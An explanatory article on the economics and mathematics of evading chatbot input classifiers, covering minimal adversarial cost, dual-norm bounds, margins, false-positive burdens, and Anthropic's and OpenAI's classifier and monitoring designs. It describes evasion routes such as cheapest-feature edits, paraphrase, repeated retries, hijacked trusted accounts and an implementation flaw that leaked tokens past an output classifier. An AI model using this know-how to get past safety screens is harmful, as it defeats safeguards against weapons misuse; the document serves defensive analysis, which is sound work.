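# Evading classifiers that screen chatbot inputs: attacker costs and safety margins

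## What input classifiers do and what evading them costs

An input classifier is a model that scores each message a user sends to a chatbot and blocks those that score above a threshold. AI developers put such classifiers in front of large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude) mainly to stop requests that could lead to severe harm, such as those for help with a biological weapon. The language models are trained to refuse these requests but sometimes comply anyway. Evasion means changing a harmful input so that the classifier lets it through while it still serves the attacker's purpose.

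The formal study of evasion grew out of spam filtering. It assumes that the attacker has an ideal message, the one they would send if there were no classifier, and loses something with every change to it. The attacker's budget is the largest loss they will accept, which usually depends on what success is worth to them. If every message that gets through would mean a loss larger than the budget, the classifier has worked even though it can be evaded.

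### The path of one message

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design from Anthropic that screens both a chatbot's inputs and its outputs. When a user asks how to purify a restricted chemical, for example, the message first goes to an input classifier, a language model fine-tuned (trained further on one narrow task) to judge a whole input at once. If the classifier passes the message, the main model begins to answer, and an output classifier scores the answer at each token (a word or part of one). Each score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If a score crosses the threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

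Separate input and output classifiers can miss harmful exchanges, because an answer can look harmless without the question. Anthropic later replaced them with an exchange classifier, which judges the model's output together with the input that produced it. This increased compute use by half, so the company added a first-stage screen that needs less compute. In the resulting system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the screen checks all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifiers. Because a flag at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, that stage can raise many false alarms without disrupting users.

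OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's flagship model. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Anything it flags goes to a slower reasoning model, which classifies the generated answer by threat type and blocks high-risk ones. Getting past the input classifier therefore means avoiding a block in Anthropic's 2025 design, which stops any message that scores too high, but only avoiding a closer check in OpenAI's.

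Companies can still review a conversation after it ends. OpenAI passes accounts that reach certain risk levels to deeper automated review, and some of them to human reviewers, who can restrict or ban the account. Anthropic also reviews past activity. A review over 30 days found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, which covers a company report from September 2026.

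The software around the classifiers also matters, because it can contain errors that no theory of scores and thresholds would predict. During tests of the 2025 system, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a single bypass that works for many different harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an implementation error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

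### Scores, thresholds and features

A classifier can err by blocking a harmless message, called a false positive, or by passing a harmful one, called a missed attack. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages, so the defender can't use it to reduce both errors without changing the classifier itself.

Even a small false-positive rate matters because nearly all traffic is harmless. Anthropic reports that its newer system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, or 500 in every million.

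A feature is any measurable property of the input that goes into the score, such as whether the word "free" appears, in the case of a spam filter. The simplest classifiers are linear, which means they multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. To get a blocked input through, the attacker has to close the gap between this total and the blocking threshold.

A linear probe does the same arithmetic, but its features are a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a message. The model has to compute them anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than classifiers that read text, because an attacker chooses the words and has no direct control over the activations. Whether that holds is an empirical question. Probes also complicate the theory, because the attacker's effort goes into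 changing words while the probe weighs activations.

### Spam filtering as a game

Fawcett (2004) complained in *“In vivo” spam filtering* that most researchers treated spam filtering as a static problem. They trained a filter on a fixed set of old mail and tested it on more of the same, while spammers studied how the filters behaved and rewrote their mail accordingly.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer. The filter's utility rises with correct decisions and falls with mistakes. The spammer's utility rises when a spam message gets through and falls by a set amount for each feature he changes. The model assumes that people who send legitimate mail don't alter their messages in response to the filter.

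Their filter used naive Bayes, a method that asks of each feature how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds up the logarithms of those ratios:

LO(x) = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

gap(x) = LO(x) − threshold

The filter blocks message x when the gap is above zero. The threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error, so an owner who especially wants to avoid losing real mail sets it high. The spammer then looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that lowers LO(x) by at least the gap. Dalvi and colleagues called the result the minimum cost camouflage. Its cost is the minimal adversarial cost, the lowest cost of any input that the classifier passes. The spammer uses the camouflage if it costs less than he gains by getting through, and otherwise sends the original message.

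The filter can adjust for such disguises. For each incoming message, it calculates which original spam messages would have had this one as their easiest disguise and adds their probabilities to the chance that the message is spam. Innocent-looking words then count less in a message's favour.

All of this takes a lot of knowledge for granted:

- Each player knows the other's prices and gains, and the spammer knows the filter's exact model.
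- The spammer assumes that the filter is unaware of him.
- The filter assumes that the spammer picks the cheapest disguise every time, and that nobody has tampered with the mail it learned from.

Dalvi and colleagues conceded that full knowledge is unlikely in practice, though they thought each side could make a rough guess.

The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 units for getting a message through and lost 1 for each word added, so he could add up to 20 words without a net loss. When blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in their original form and all 481 once the spammer could add words. A filter built to account for the spammer's changes missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages. When the spammer could only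 replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the filter that accounted for his changes missed 164.

The recovery from 481 to 93 is impressive, but it depended heavily on giving the filter the attacker's prices and budget. A spammer who had different prices or played badly would not produce the disguises the filter was designed to detect. When the word-adding version of the game was played repeatedly, the two sides never reached a stable state, because words that worked as camouflage in one round became signs of spam in the next and then fell out of use. The anticipating filter still did better than the plain one in every round.

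In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of a filter. They asked how an attacker could learn enough about a hidden filter to get past it.

### Four things an attacker pays for

Dalvi and colleagues modelled the cost of *changing the message*. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with the same title as theirs, gives an example from fraud, in which a thief makes many small transactions because he expects one huge one to attract attention. He gets the money more slowly and has to do more work.

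An attacker also has to search for a change that works. Each try is a query, a test input sent to see whether the classifier blocks it. A single query takes little effort, but the whole search can take a lot, and published block rates can leave this out. Dataconomy's *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* (2025) reports a simulated test of a biology monitor in which OpenAI's models declined 98.7% of risky prompts. OpenAI acknowledged that the test did not cover users who try again after a block. If every new attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding at least once in 53 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from a block and a provider may tighten its screens after several, so 53 only gives a sense of scale. OpenAI ran a test on GPT-6 Astra that does count retries, in which the model passes only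 if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, but that test covers the model without its classifiers.

An attacker who is caught may lose their account as well as the answer they wanted. This makes searching for an input that evades the classifier riskier than it looks, since each failed query leaves a record for someone to review. How much riskier depends on how easily the attacker can open another account.

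Finally, an attacker who gets through may receive a less useful answer, because a request vague enough to evade the classifier can get a vague reply. Anthropic found that some bypasses cut a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. This should hurt novices most. Sharma and colleagues point out that non-experts usually cannot check a scientific claim, and that a complex process requires good answers to many separate questions.

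Most formal models count only the changes. The cost function in Lowd and Meek, the rule that gives the attacker's loss from sending some other input in place of the ideal message, is typical:

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵃ is the ideal message and aᵢ is the penalty for changing feature i by one unit. The formula has no term for failed attempts or a lost account. It could account for a ruined answer only through the penalties aᵢ, which someone would have to know in advance. That works tolerably for spam, because a spammer can read his own message and judge whether it still sells anything, but someone attacking a chatbot sees the damage only after the model answers.

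Dalvi and colleagues allowed for a penalty when the filter blocks a message, but set it to zero in their experiments. Because their spammer always sends something, a harsher penalty would only make him willing to spend more on camouflage. Dritsoula et al. (2017) are an exception, with an attacker who weighs the benefit of an attack against the cost of detection.

Leaving out three of the four costs makes attackers look better off than they are. A defender who plans on that basis will err towards strictness, which is tolerable if the model gets the cost of changes right. If the model overstates that cost, the omissions may not offset the error, and the defender may be too lenient.

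### Who screens inputs in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe such screening in documents from September and October 2026. OpenAI says its two-stage system scans messages in all conversations with GPT-6 Astra for biological and chemical harm and for cybersecurity harm.

In the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports classifiers or automated filters against chemical and biological weapons for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.1. It does not specify how the screening is split between the user's message and the model's answer. The safeguards on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also restrict biology research that could be used for good or harm. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Says It Blocked AI Misuse After Its Whistleblower's Safety Warning*, the company added these restrictions because the safeguards on its 2025 models were aimed mostly at novices trying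 to recreate known weapons, and it no longer feels able to say that its models offer little to sophisticated users.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a "wider safety margin". A margin is how much stricter the defender sets the threshold so that an attacker with a given budget still fails. The company accepts that its classifiers will still block some benign work as a result.

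Both companies apply different safeguards to different users. Anthropic offers vetted organisations the model behind Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.1. OpenAI loosens some restrictions for verified researchers and tightens them for accounts it considers risky. An attacker might therefore find it easier to take over a trusted account than to reword a message, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for.

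### What the different kinds of evidence can show

A theorem covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but those assumptions can be restrictive. Dalvi and colleagues proved that their game always has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone, when each change to a message either costs exactly one unit or is impossible. The proof cannot show whether real attackers face such costs.

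In controlled experiments, the researcher sets the limits on the attacker. Such an experiment can show that 20 added words were enough to defeat a particular filter completely, but it gives no reason to think that a real spammer could add only 20.

Red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to defeat a defence in order to measure it, tests the defence against human ingenuity and captures the labour of searching for a bypass. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. One success proves that a bypass exists, but if everyone fails, there may still be one that these people did not find for that reward. Unlike attackers, authorised testers do not have to fear a ban, and OpenAI told its outside testers which stage had blocked them, which makes searching easier than it is for a customer. But a real attacker may have more time, or value success at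 far more than $15,000.

Of the four, only observation of real users captures actual motives and fear of being caught. But it is limited to what the developer noticed, so it misses anyone who got past every screen and the later review. Scripps News reports that Anthropic could not tell whether the people behind the 35 or so research efforts it counted intended harm. Those described in detail were working scientists.

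## Theory: the cheapest way past a known classifier

An attacker who knows every weight in a classifier and its threshold can calculate the cheapest evasion without experiments. Real attackers rarely know this much, but assuming they do shows a defender the worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend the assumption for that reason in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. A defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but not necessarily the reverse.

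Lowd and Meek write minimal adversarial cost, the lowest cost of any input that the classifier passes, as

MAC(c, a) = min { a(x) : c(x) = 0 }

Here c is the classifier, which returns 0 for an input it passes and 1 for an input it blocks, and a is the cost function. The definition applies to any classifier and cost function, but how hard the answer is to compute depends heavily on both.

### The gap and the dual norm

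A linear classifier with weights w blocks a message x when its score w·x, the weighted sum of its features, exceeds the threshold T. The gap for the ideal message xᵃ is g = w·xᵃ − T. If the attacker changes the message by δ (a list with one change for each feature), the score changes by w·δ. To get through, the attacker needs a δ that lowers the score by at least g.

Researchers usually measure the cost of δ with a norm, a rule for the overall size of a list of numbers:

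- l1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, so the attacker pays for each one.
- l2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squares. One big change costs more than several small ones with the same total.
- l∞ counts only the largest change. Once the attacker has changed one feature by some amount, changing all the others by as much is free.

What matters next is how far the attacker can lower the score for one unit of cost. This is the dual norm of the weights, which *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines as

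‖w‖* = max { |w·δ| : ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 }

Doubling a change doubles both its cost and its effect on the score. An attacker who spends C can therefore lower the score by at most C × ‖w‖*, and closing the gap costs at least g / ‖w‖*. The attacker never needs more than that, because they can take the most effective change of unit cost and scale it until it closes the gap exactly. So for a linear classifier

MAC = g / ‖w‖*

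*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves this for all ℓp norms with Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ₚ ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) describes the same result geometrically. If a ball centered on the message grows until it touches the boundary between blocked and passed inputs, its radius is the size of the smallest change that reaches the boundary.

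For weights w = (3, 1, 0.5) and a gap of 2, the formula gives:

| Cost | Dual norm | Value for these weights | Minimal cost | Cheapest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | largest weight | 3 | 0.67 | (−0.67, 0, 0) |
| l2 | l2 norm of the weights | 3.20 | 0.62 | (−0.59, −0.20, −0.10) |
| l∞ | sum of the weights | 4.5 | 0.44 | (−0.44, −0.44, −0.44) |

(Where weights are negative, the dual norm ignores their signs.)

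All three changes lower the score by 2. Their costs are in different units, so the l∞ attacker's job isn't easier just because 0.44 is the smallest number. For an attacker whose cost is the total size of all the changes, the l∞ change has a cost of 1.33, twice the minimum.

For any one linear classifier, switching norms multiplies the cost of disguising every message by the same factor, so the messages that are easiest to disguise stay the easiest. But switching norms can change which of two classifiers is safer. A classifier with weights (2, 2, 2) and the same gap as the one in the table has a minimal cost of 1.00 under l1 and 0.33 under l∞, which makes it safer than the table's classifier against an l1 attacker but weaker against an l∞ attacker.

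A defender can use the same formula to choose a classifier. Suppose several linear classifiers all separate the harmful training examples from the harmless ones, and each is scaled so that every example scores at least 1 unit on the correct side of the threshold. Disguising any of the harmful examples then requires a change of size at least 1 / ‖w‖*, so the classifier whose weights have the smallest dual norm gives the best guarantee. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* credits this result to Ben-Tal and colleagues. The result only helps a defender who knows which norm describes the attacker.

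### When one feature is enough

Lowd and Meek's cost function is a weighted l1 norm, in which changing feature i by one unit costs aᵢ. Under this rule the attacker never needs to touch more than one feature, the one with the highest ratio of weight to cost. To prove it, call that highest ratio r. Any change that gets through satisfies

g ≤ Σᵢ |wᵢ| |δᵢ| = Σᵢ (|wᵢ| / aᵢ) × aᵢ|δᵢ| ≤ r × Σᵢ aᵢ|δᵢ| = r × cost

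so no evasion can cost less than g / r. Changing only the feature with ratio r, by just enough to close the gap, costs exactly g / r. The reasoning is the same as for a shopper who finds one seller with the lowest price and unlimited stock, and has no reason to visit the others.

With the weights (3, 1, 0.5) and equal feature costs, the attacker does best to lower the first feature. If the feature costs are (6, 1, 1), the ratios of weight to cost become 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The attacker's best option is then to lower the second feature by 2 units, which costs 2, whereas lowering either of the others alone would cost 4. A heavy weight therefore protects the defender poorly when the attacker can change that feature at low cost, and does the defender little harm when changing it would ruin the attacker's message.

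The proof assumes that the attacker can change the best feature without limit. But a word count can't fall below zero, so an attacker may use up the best feature and have to move on to the next one. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, consider features that the attacker cannot alter, which drop out of the calculation, and features that cost nothing to alter. If a feature that costs nothing to alter has any weight and the attacker can change it far enough, the minimal cost of evading a linear classifier is zero.

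Under l1 costs, a defender can raise the attacker's cost by spreading weight over many features. Splitting the total weight of 4.5 evenly, as (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), doubles the cost of closing a gap of 2 from 0.67 to 1.33. Splitting it over 45 features, with a weight of 0.1 each, raises the cost to 20. The cost to an l∞ attacker is 0.44 in every case, because l∞ counts only the largest change to any feature, so the attacker can change all of them by that amount at no extra cost. These figures assume the gap stays fixed. Retraining a real classifier would also change the gap, and could reduce accuracy if a few features are the best evidence of harm.

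### Yes-or-no features

Many text classifiers record only whether a word is present, so an attacker can't lower a feature by a fraction and must either remove the word or leave it. If every change counts equally, the attacker can make the fewest changes by starting with the one that lowers the score most and continuing in order until the score crosses the threshold. Lowd and Meek used this method to compute the exact minimum number of changes needed to evade their spam filters.

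If all three words in the example are present and each removal costs 1, closing a gap of 2 takes one removal, at a cost of 1 instead of 0.67. Closing a gap of 4 takes two removals. Removals alone can't close a gap of 5, because removing all three words lowers the score by only 4.5, so the attacker would need to add words with negative weights. A classifier with yes-or-no features can therefore be impossible to evade with the available changes, even though the dual-norm formula always gives a finite cost.

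The calculation is harder when features have different costs. With feature costs of (6, 1, 1) and a gap of 2, removing the second word still gives the largest reduction in score per unit of cost, but it lowers the score by only 1, and removing the third word as well brings the total reduction to only 1.5. The cheapest evasion is therefore to remove the first word, at a cost of 6, which is three times the cost with continuous features. In general, this is a form of the knapsack problem, for which no known method is both exact and fast in every case.

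Spreading the weights more evenly also makes a filter harder to evade. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on the same 500,000 Hotmail messages. The maximum entropy filter had more large weights and was easier to evade. Depending on the word list, the typical disguise they found changed 10 to 12 words for the maximum entropy filter and 23 to 34 for the naive Bayes filter. Their search did not always find the disguise with the fewest changes, but more than half the time it came within 17% of that minimum.

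### Classifiers that are not linear

Nelson and colleagues showed that the one-feature result holds for any classifier whose blocked region is convex, not just for linear classifiers. Convex means that the classifier also blocks everything on the straight line between any two inputs it blocks. Suppose the classifier passes a message that changes several features at a total cost of C. That message is a weighted average of messages that each change a single feature at cost C. If the classifier blocked all of those, it would also have to block their average, so at least one of them gets through. The attacker therefore only needs to check each feature in both directions.

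A system has a convex blocked region if, for example, it blocks only inputs that two linear classifiers both flag. Evading either classifier is enough, so the smallest change that gets an input through is the smaller of the changes needed to evade each one, whatever norm measures it. Evading either stage is also enough when a fast screen sits in front of a stronger classifier. The screen can save a lot of computing, but it can't make evasion require a larger change than the stronger classifier would on its own.

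If the system instead blocks whatever either classifier flags, the attacker has to get past both, and the region of allowed inputs is convex. The minimal cost is at least the higher of the two classifiers' minimal costs, and the lowest-cost evasion may change several features. Standard convex optimisation methods can find it efficiently. Nelson and colleagues describe the remaining combination, a convex blocked region with a cost other than l1, as hard in general.

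Neural networks usually have neither kind of convexity. A small example shows what a defender can still calculate. Take a classifier with one feature x, a score of √x and a threshold of 1, and let the ideal message have x = 4. Its score is 2, so the gap is 1. The attacker has to bring x down to 1, which costs exactly 3. For a real network nobody can read off the answer like this, and the defender has to use substitutes:

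| Method | Calculation in the example | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local linear approximation | gap ÷ slope at the ideal message = 1 ÷ 0.25 | 4 | estimate, can be too high or too low |
| Limit on the score's rate of change | gap ÷ steepest slope from 1 to 4 = 1 ÷ 0.5 | 2 | lower bound |
| An attack that succeeds | someone finds that x = 0.5 gets through | 3.5 | upper bound |

Local linear approximation treats the classifier as linear around the ideal message, using the score's slope in each direction as the weight. The estimate is gap / ‖slopes‖*. It is too high in the example because the score falls more steeply as x gets smaller. The error can be much worse if the score has levelled off near its maximum, where the slopes are almost zero and evasion looks nearly impossible. Carlini and colleagues warn of defences that flatten the score in this way. Attacks that follow the slope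 then fail, even though just as many inputs get through as before.

The lower bound requires a number L such that the score never changes by more than L per unit of cost. Lowering the score by g then has a cost of at least g / L. For a linear classifier, L is the dual norm of its weights, and the bound is exact. For a neural network, L has to allow for the steepest slope anywhere the attacker could reach, so g / L may be far below the true cost. A defender who relies on this bound will be safe but may block more harmless messages than necessary.

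Most published figures come from attacks, and so overstate robustness. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under every permitted change. Computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning no known method stays fast as the problem grows, and proofs of robustness often understate it by a lot. The benchmark therefore estimates it with a set of strong attacks. On one standard set of small photographs, the top model classified 92.23% of the unaltered images correctly, but only 66.56% when an attacker could shift each colour value by about 3% of its range. A better attack could lower that figure further. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) reports that progress on the benchmark has plateaued in recent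 years.

### Is distance a cost?

The formulas so far measure the attacker's loss as the distance from the ideal message. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object that few real attackers have to stay close to a given input. In the research they criticise, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. Real attackers choose their own starting point and change it as much as they like, as long as the result works. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, and someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture because viewers will tolerate it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers need changes too small to notice, and found no compelling case.

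Gilmer and colleagues also tried a less restricted attack on the best available defence for a classifier of handwritten digits. The defence was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they let the attacker alter the background freely while leaving the digit readable, the defence failed every time. Designing it for larger distances would not have helped, because the altered images were so far from the originals that images of other digits lay within the same distance.

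A small change can also move an input into a different class. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* measured how close two images of different classes can be. In a set of German traffic signs, two different signs differed by no more than 0.07 in any pixel, on the same scale from 0 to 1. In a set of handwritten digits, the closest pair of different digits differed by as much as 0.88 in a pixel. A limit on pixel changes that is too small to turn one digit in the set into another can therefore still be large enough to turn one road sign into another.

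Attackers may not need to change their messages at all. In the test set attack, named by Gilmer and colleagues, someone submits ordinary examples until the classifier gets one wrong. Every classifier with a measurable error rate is vulnerable to this. The attacker has many ideal messages that would serve equally well and can start from whichever needs the least disguise. If the classifier already misses one of them, the minimal adversarial cost is zero, even if the others would need large changes.

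This objection weakens the dual-norm formula much more than it weakens the idea of minimal adversarial cost. Lowd and Meek's definition accepts any cost function, including one that assigns zero cost to switching between equally useful messages. But nobody knows how to write down such a function, let alone minimise it. Gilmer and colleagues also leave room for reasoning about costs, noting that a malware detector that makes mistakes can still be worth having if it relies on features that are hard for the attacker to alter.

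Carlini and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the 2018 critique, accept that robustness to small changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but reply that a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. Croce and colleagues likewise call small-change robustness necessary but not sufficient. The argument holds as long as a real attacker can make those small changes, since having more options can't make the easiest attack harder.

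But a necessary condition may still not be worth meeting. Gilmer and colleagues point out that many of these defences make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, which makes the test set attack easier. They reproduce a comparison in which one image classifier trained to resist small changes was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers sent at least 7.1% of the inputs. Attackers surely send a much smaller share of a chatbot's inputs. But the comparison counts all errors equally, and missing a request for help with a weapon is far worse than mislabelling a photograph, so the break-even share for a chatbot's input classifier would be lower.

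### Words and activations

Distance is a poorer measure of an attacker's cost for text than for images. If a spammer replaces "cheap" with "inexpensive", a weighted l1 cost counts both the word removed and the word added, although the advertisement has lost almost nothing. Setting both weights near zero doesn't solve the problem, because the spammer could then delete "cheap" at almost no cost without replacing it. The formula adds a separate cost for each change, so it cannot represent two changes that cancel each other out.

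The error grows with the length of the rewrite. A paraphrase that changes 40 words has a cost of 40 by a simple count, but it may take only a minute to write and make exactly the same request. A defender who trusted the count would overestimate the attacker's cost and set the threshold too leniently. Weighted costs better handle the opposite case, in which one small change ruins the message. Nelson and colleagues suggest assigning a high cost to changing a part the spammer needs, such as the web address the message advertises.

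Resistance to small edits is still a necessary condition for a secure classifier when the input is text. If swapping two or three words gets a harmful request through with its meaning intact, an attacker who can rewrite the whole request can get through too. Small edits are therefore useful for exposing a weak classifier, but one that withstands them may still be easy to evade by paraphrase.

For a linear probe, the reply needs further evidence. The probe computes w·h(x), where h(x) is the activations that the language model produces from the text x. The dual-norm formula gives the exact distance the activations must move to close the gap, if they can move in any direction. But the attacker can only reach activations that some text produces. Carlini and colleagues observe that most research assumes direct control over a classifier's features, as with the pixels of an image, and that this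 assumption can fail for language. A probe might be very sensitive to a tiny shift in activations that no text could cause, in which case an attacker couldn't exploit that sensitivity.

For a probe, g / ‖w‖* is thus a lower bound on how far the activations have to move. To turn it into a bound on the attacker's cost, a defender would need to know how far the activations can move for each unit of that cost. If the most they can move is K, evasion costs at least

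g / (K × ‖w‖*)

A paraphrase that costs the attacker nothing will usually still move the activations. When it does, no finite K can bound the movement per unit of cost, and the guaranteed minimum cost of evasion falls to zero. The true cost may be much higher, because the free paraphrases may all leave the activations on the blocked side of the threshold. Whether they do depends on the activations the language model produces for each wording, which can't be determined from the probe's weights alone.

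## Theory: how much margin a given attacker budget requires

A defender who knows what evasion costs can calculate how strict a classifier has to be. Suppose success is worth G to an attacker. The attacker will then make any change that costs less than G and none that costs more. A change of cost C lowers a linear classifier's score by at most C times the dual norm of its weights, so this attacker can lower it by at most G × ‖w‖*. The defender can cancel that by moving the blocking threshold T down by the same amount:

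new threshold = T − G × ‖w‖*

Lowering the threshold T by a margin of G × ‖w‖* ensures that any message that scored above T before the attacker disguised it will still score above the new threshold afterwards. For weights w = (3, 1, 0.5) and a gain G of 0.5, the margin is 1.5 if the attacker's effort is measured by the total size of all changes (l1) and 2.25 if it is measured by the largest change alone (l∞).

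*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) extends the rule to costs that don't rise in proportion to distance. The defender finds the greatest distance an attacker can move before the cost exceeds the gain, and multiplies it by the dual norm. When each further change costs less than the one before, a small increase in G can require a much larger margin. If the cost is ln(1 + distance), a gain of 2 covers a distance of 6.4 and a gain of 3 covers 19.1, so a 50% increase in the gain roughly triples the margin.

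G is the value of success minus the value of the attacker's outside option, which is their best alternative to defeating this classifier, such as using another model. A better outside option lowers G and so reduces the margin this defender needs, but it doesn't make anyone safer.

### A game in which the defender moves first

The standard model behind the margin rule comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). A player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant then changes inputs in response. Jury wants to classify as many inputs as possible correctly, judged by what they were before the changes. Contestant receives 1 for an accepted input and −1 for a rejected one, minus the cost of the change. Turning a rejection into an acceptance is therefore worth 2, so Contestant changes an input only if that costs less than 2.

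In both versions of the game, Jury knows the cost function and must commit to a classifier without seeing how anyone responds. In the full version, Jury also knows how common each input is and its correct label, and Contestant knows all of this and the classifier. In a more realistic version, Jury learns the frequencies and labels from labelled examples, while Contestant knows the cost function and the classifier.

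Hardt and colleagues deliberately give Contestant the classifier, arguing that secrecy is a poor defence because details leak and outsiders can learn a lot from a classifier's decisions. Contestant isn't necessarily dishonest. In their opening example, a school admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, so parents buy books nobody will read. Parents of good and bad pupils alike can do this, whereas in Dalvi and colleagues' spam game only the spammer adapts.

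The game can be solved efficiently when costs are separable, meaning that the cost of a change depends only on the difference in value between the starting point and the end point. For spam, that would be the difference in how useful the two messages are to the spammer. Such a cost function avoids the problem that word counts have with paraphrases, because rewording a message without making it less useful costs nothing.

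Under separable costs, the defender loses nothing by judging messages solely on their usefulness to the spammer. Whatever filter the defender uses, a spammer who has to change a message will pick the version that gives up the least usefulness. The defender can therefore block everything more useful than the most useful message that gets through, without making spammers better or worse off. The defender then only has to choose one cut-off. To stop every message with an original usefulness of U or more, the defender blocks anything above U − 2, which is the margin rule with a gain of 2. The defender can find the best cut-off by trying each candidate on the labelled examples. For a chatbot, the hard part would be constructing the scale of usefulness.

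The problem is much harder with other cost functions. Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard in general, including when the defender knows the correct label of every input. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no method can always find even a local optimum (a classifier that no small adjustment improves) in a reasonable time, provided that two classes of computational problems, P and PLS, are different, as is widely believed. A defender with a complicated cost function therefore has to settle for approximations, even if the function is exactly right.

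### The price in false positives

A margin blocks harmless messages that score close to harmful ones. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful messages are normally distributed with means of 0 and 4, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2 then blocks 2.3% of harmless messages and misses 2.3% of harmful ones. The table shows what happens when attackers can lower their messages' scores and harmless users change nothing.

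| Threshold | Harmless messages blocked | Attacks missed, no disguise | Attacks missed, scores lowered by 1 | Attacks missed, scores lowered by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 0 | 50.0% | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

If attackers can lower their scores by 1, misses at the original threshold rise to 15.9%. A margin of 1 brings them back to 2.3%, but the classifier now blocks 15.9% of harmless messages, seven times as many as before. If the defender has underestimated the attackers and they can lower their scores by 2, misses return to 15.9% despite the margin, and the classifier still blocks 15.9% of harmless messages.

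The margin of 1 lowers the miss rate by 13.6 percentage points and raises the false positive rate by the same amount, but harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones. If one message in 100,000 is harmful, the defender blocks about 100,000 additional harmless messages for each additional attack stopped. A defender might accept that to prevent help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but probably not to prevent spam.

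No popular chatbot could block 15.9% of its harmless traffic. To match Anthropic's 0.05% in the example, the threshold would have to be 3.29. The classifier would then miss 24% of undisguised attacks, and 61% of attacks if attackers could lower their scores by 1. A better classifier can solve this problem, though moving the threshold can't. If harmful messages scored 8 on average instead of 4, the same threshold would miss only 0.3% of attacks, even if attackers lowered their scores by 2. The margin a defender can use therefore depends mostly on how far apart the classifier scores harmless messages and undisguised harmful ones.

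In a two-stage system, a wide margin at the first stage mainly increases computing use. The later stage still needs its own margin, which directly increases the number of harmless requests blocked.

### The burden on honest users

A harmless user whose message is blocked may reword it and try again. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) measure this effort as "social burden", which is the least effort each person who deserves to pass would need to pass, averaged over all such people. Those who already pass count as zero.

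In the example above, if lowering the score by one unit takes one unit of effort, the social burden is 0.0085 at a threshold of 2 and 0.083 at a threshold of 1. Lowering the threshold raises the burden almost tenfold but the number of blocked messages only sevenfold, because blocked messages are also further above the lower threshold on average.

Milli and colleagues proved that the social burden is unavoidable under fairly mild conditions. They assume that looking worse to the classifier takes no resources and that looking better takes more resources the further someone has to go. As the institution becomes stricter, its accuracy against people who adapt rises to a peak and then falls, while the burden never falls. Any threshold that is more accurate against these people than the one the institution would choose if nobody adapted also imposes a higher burden. Because more strictness beyond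 the peak hurts both sides, a sensible institution chooses somewhere between ignoring strategic behaviour and maximising accuracy against it. Most earlier research had considered only those two extremes. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) lets the institution choose a point in between by adding a term to the training objective that controls how much accuracy it gives up to reduce the burden on users.

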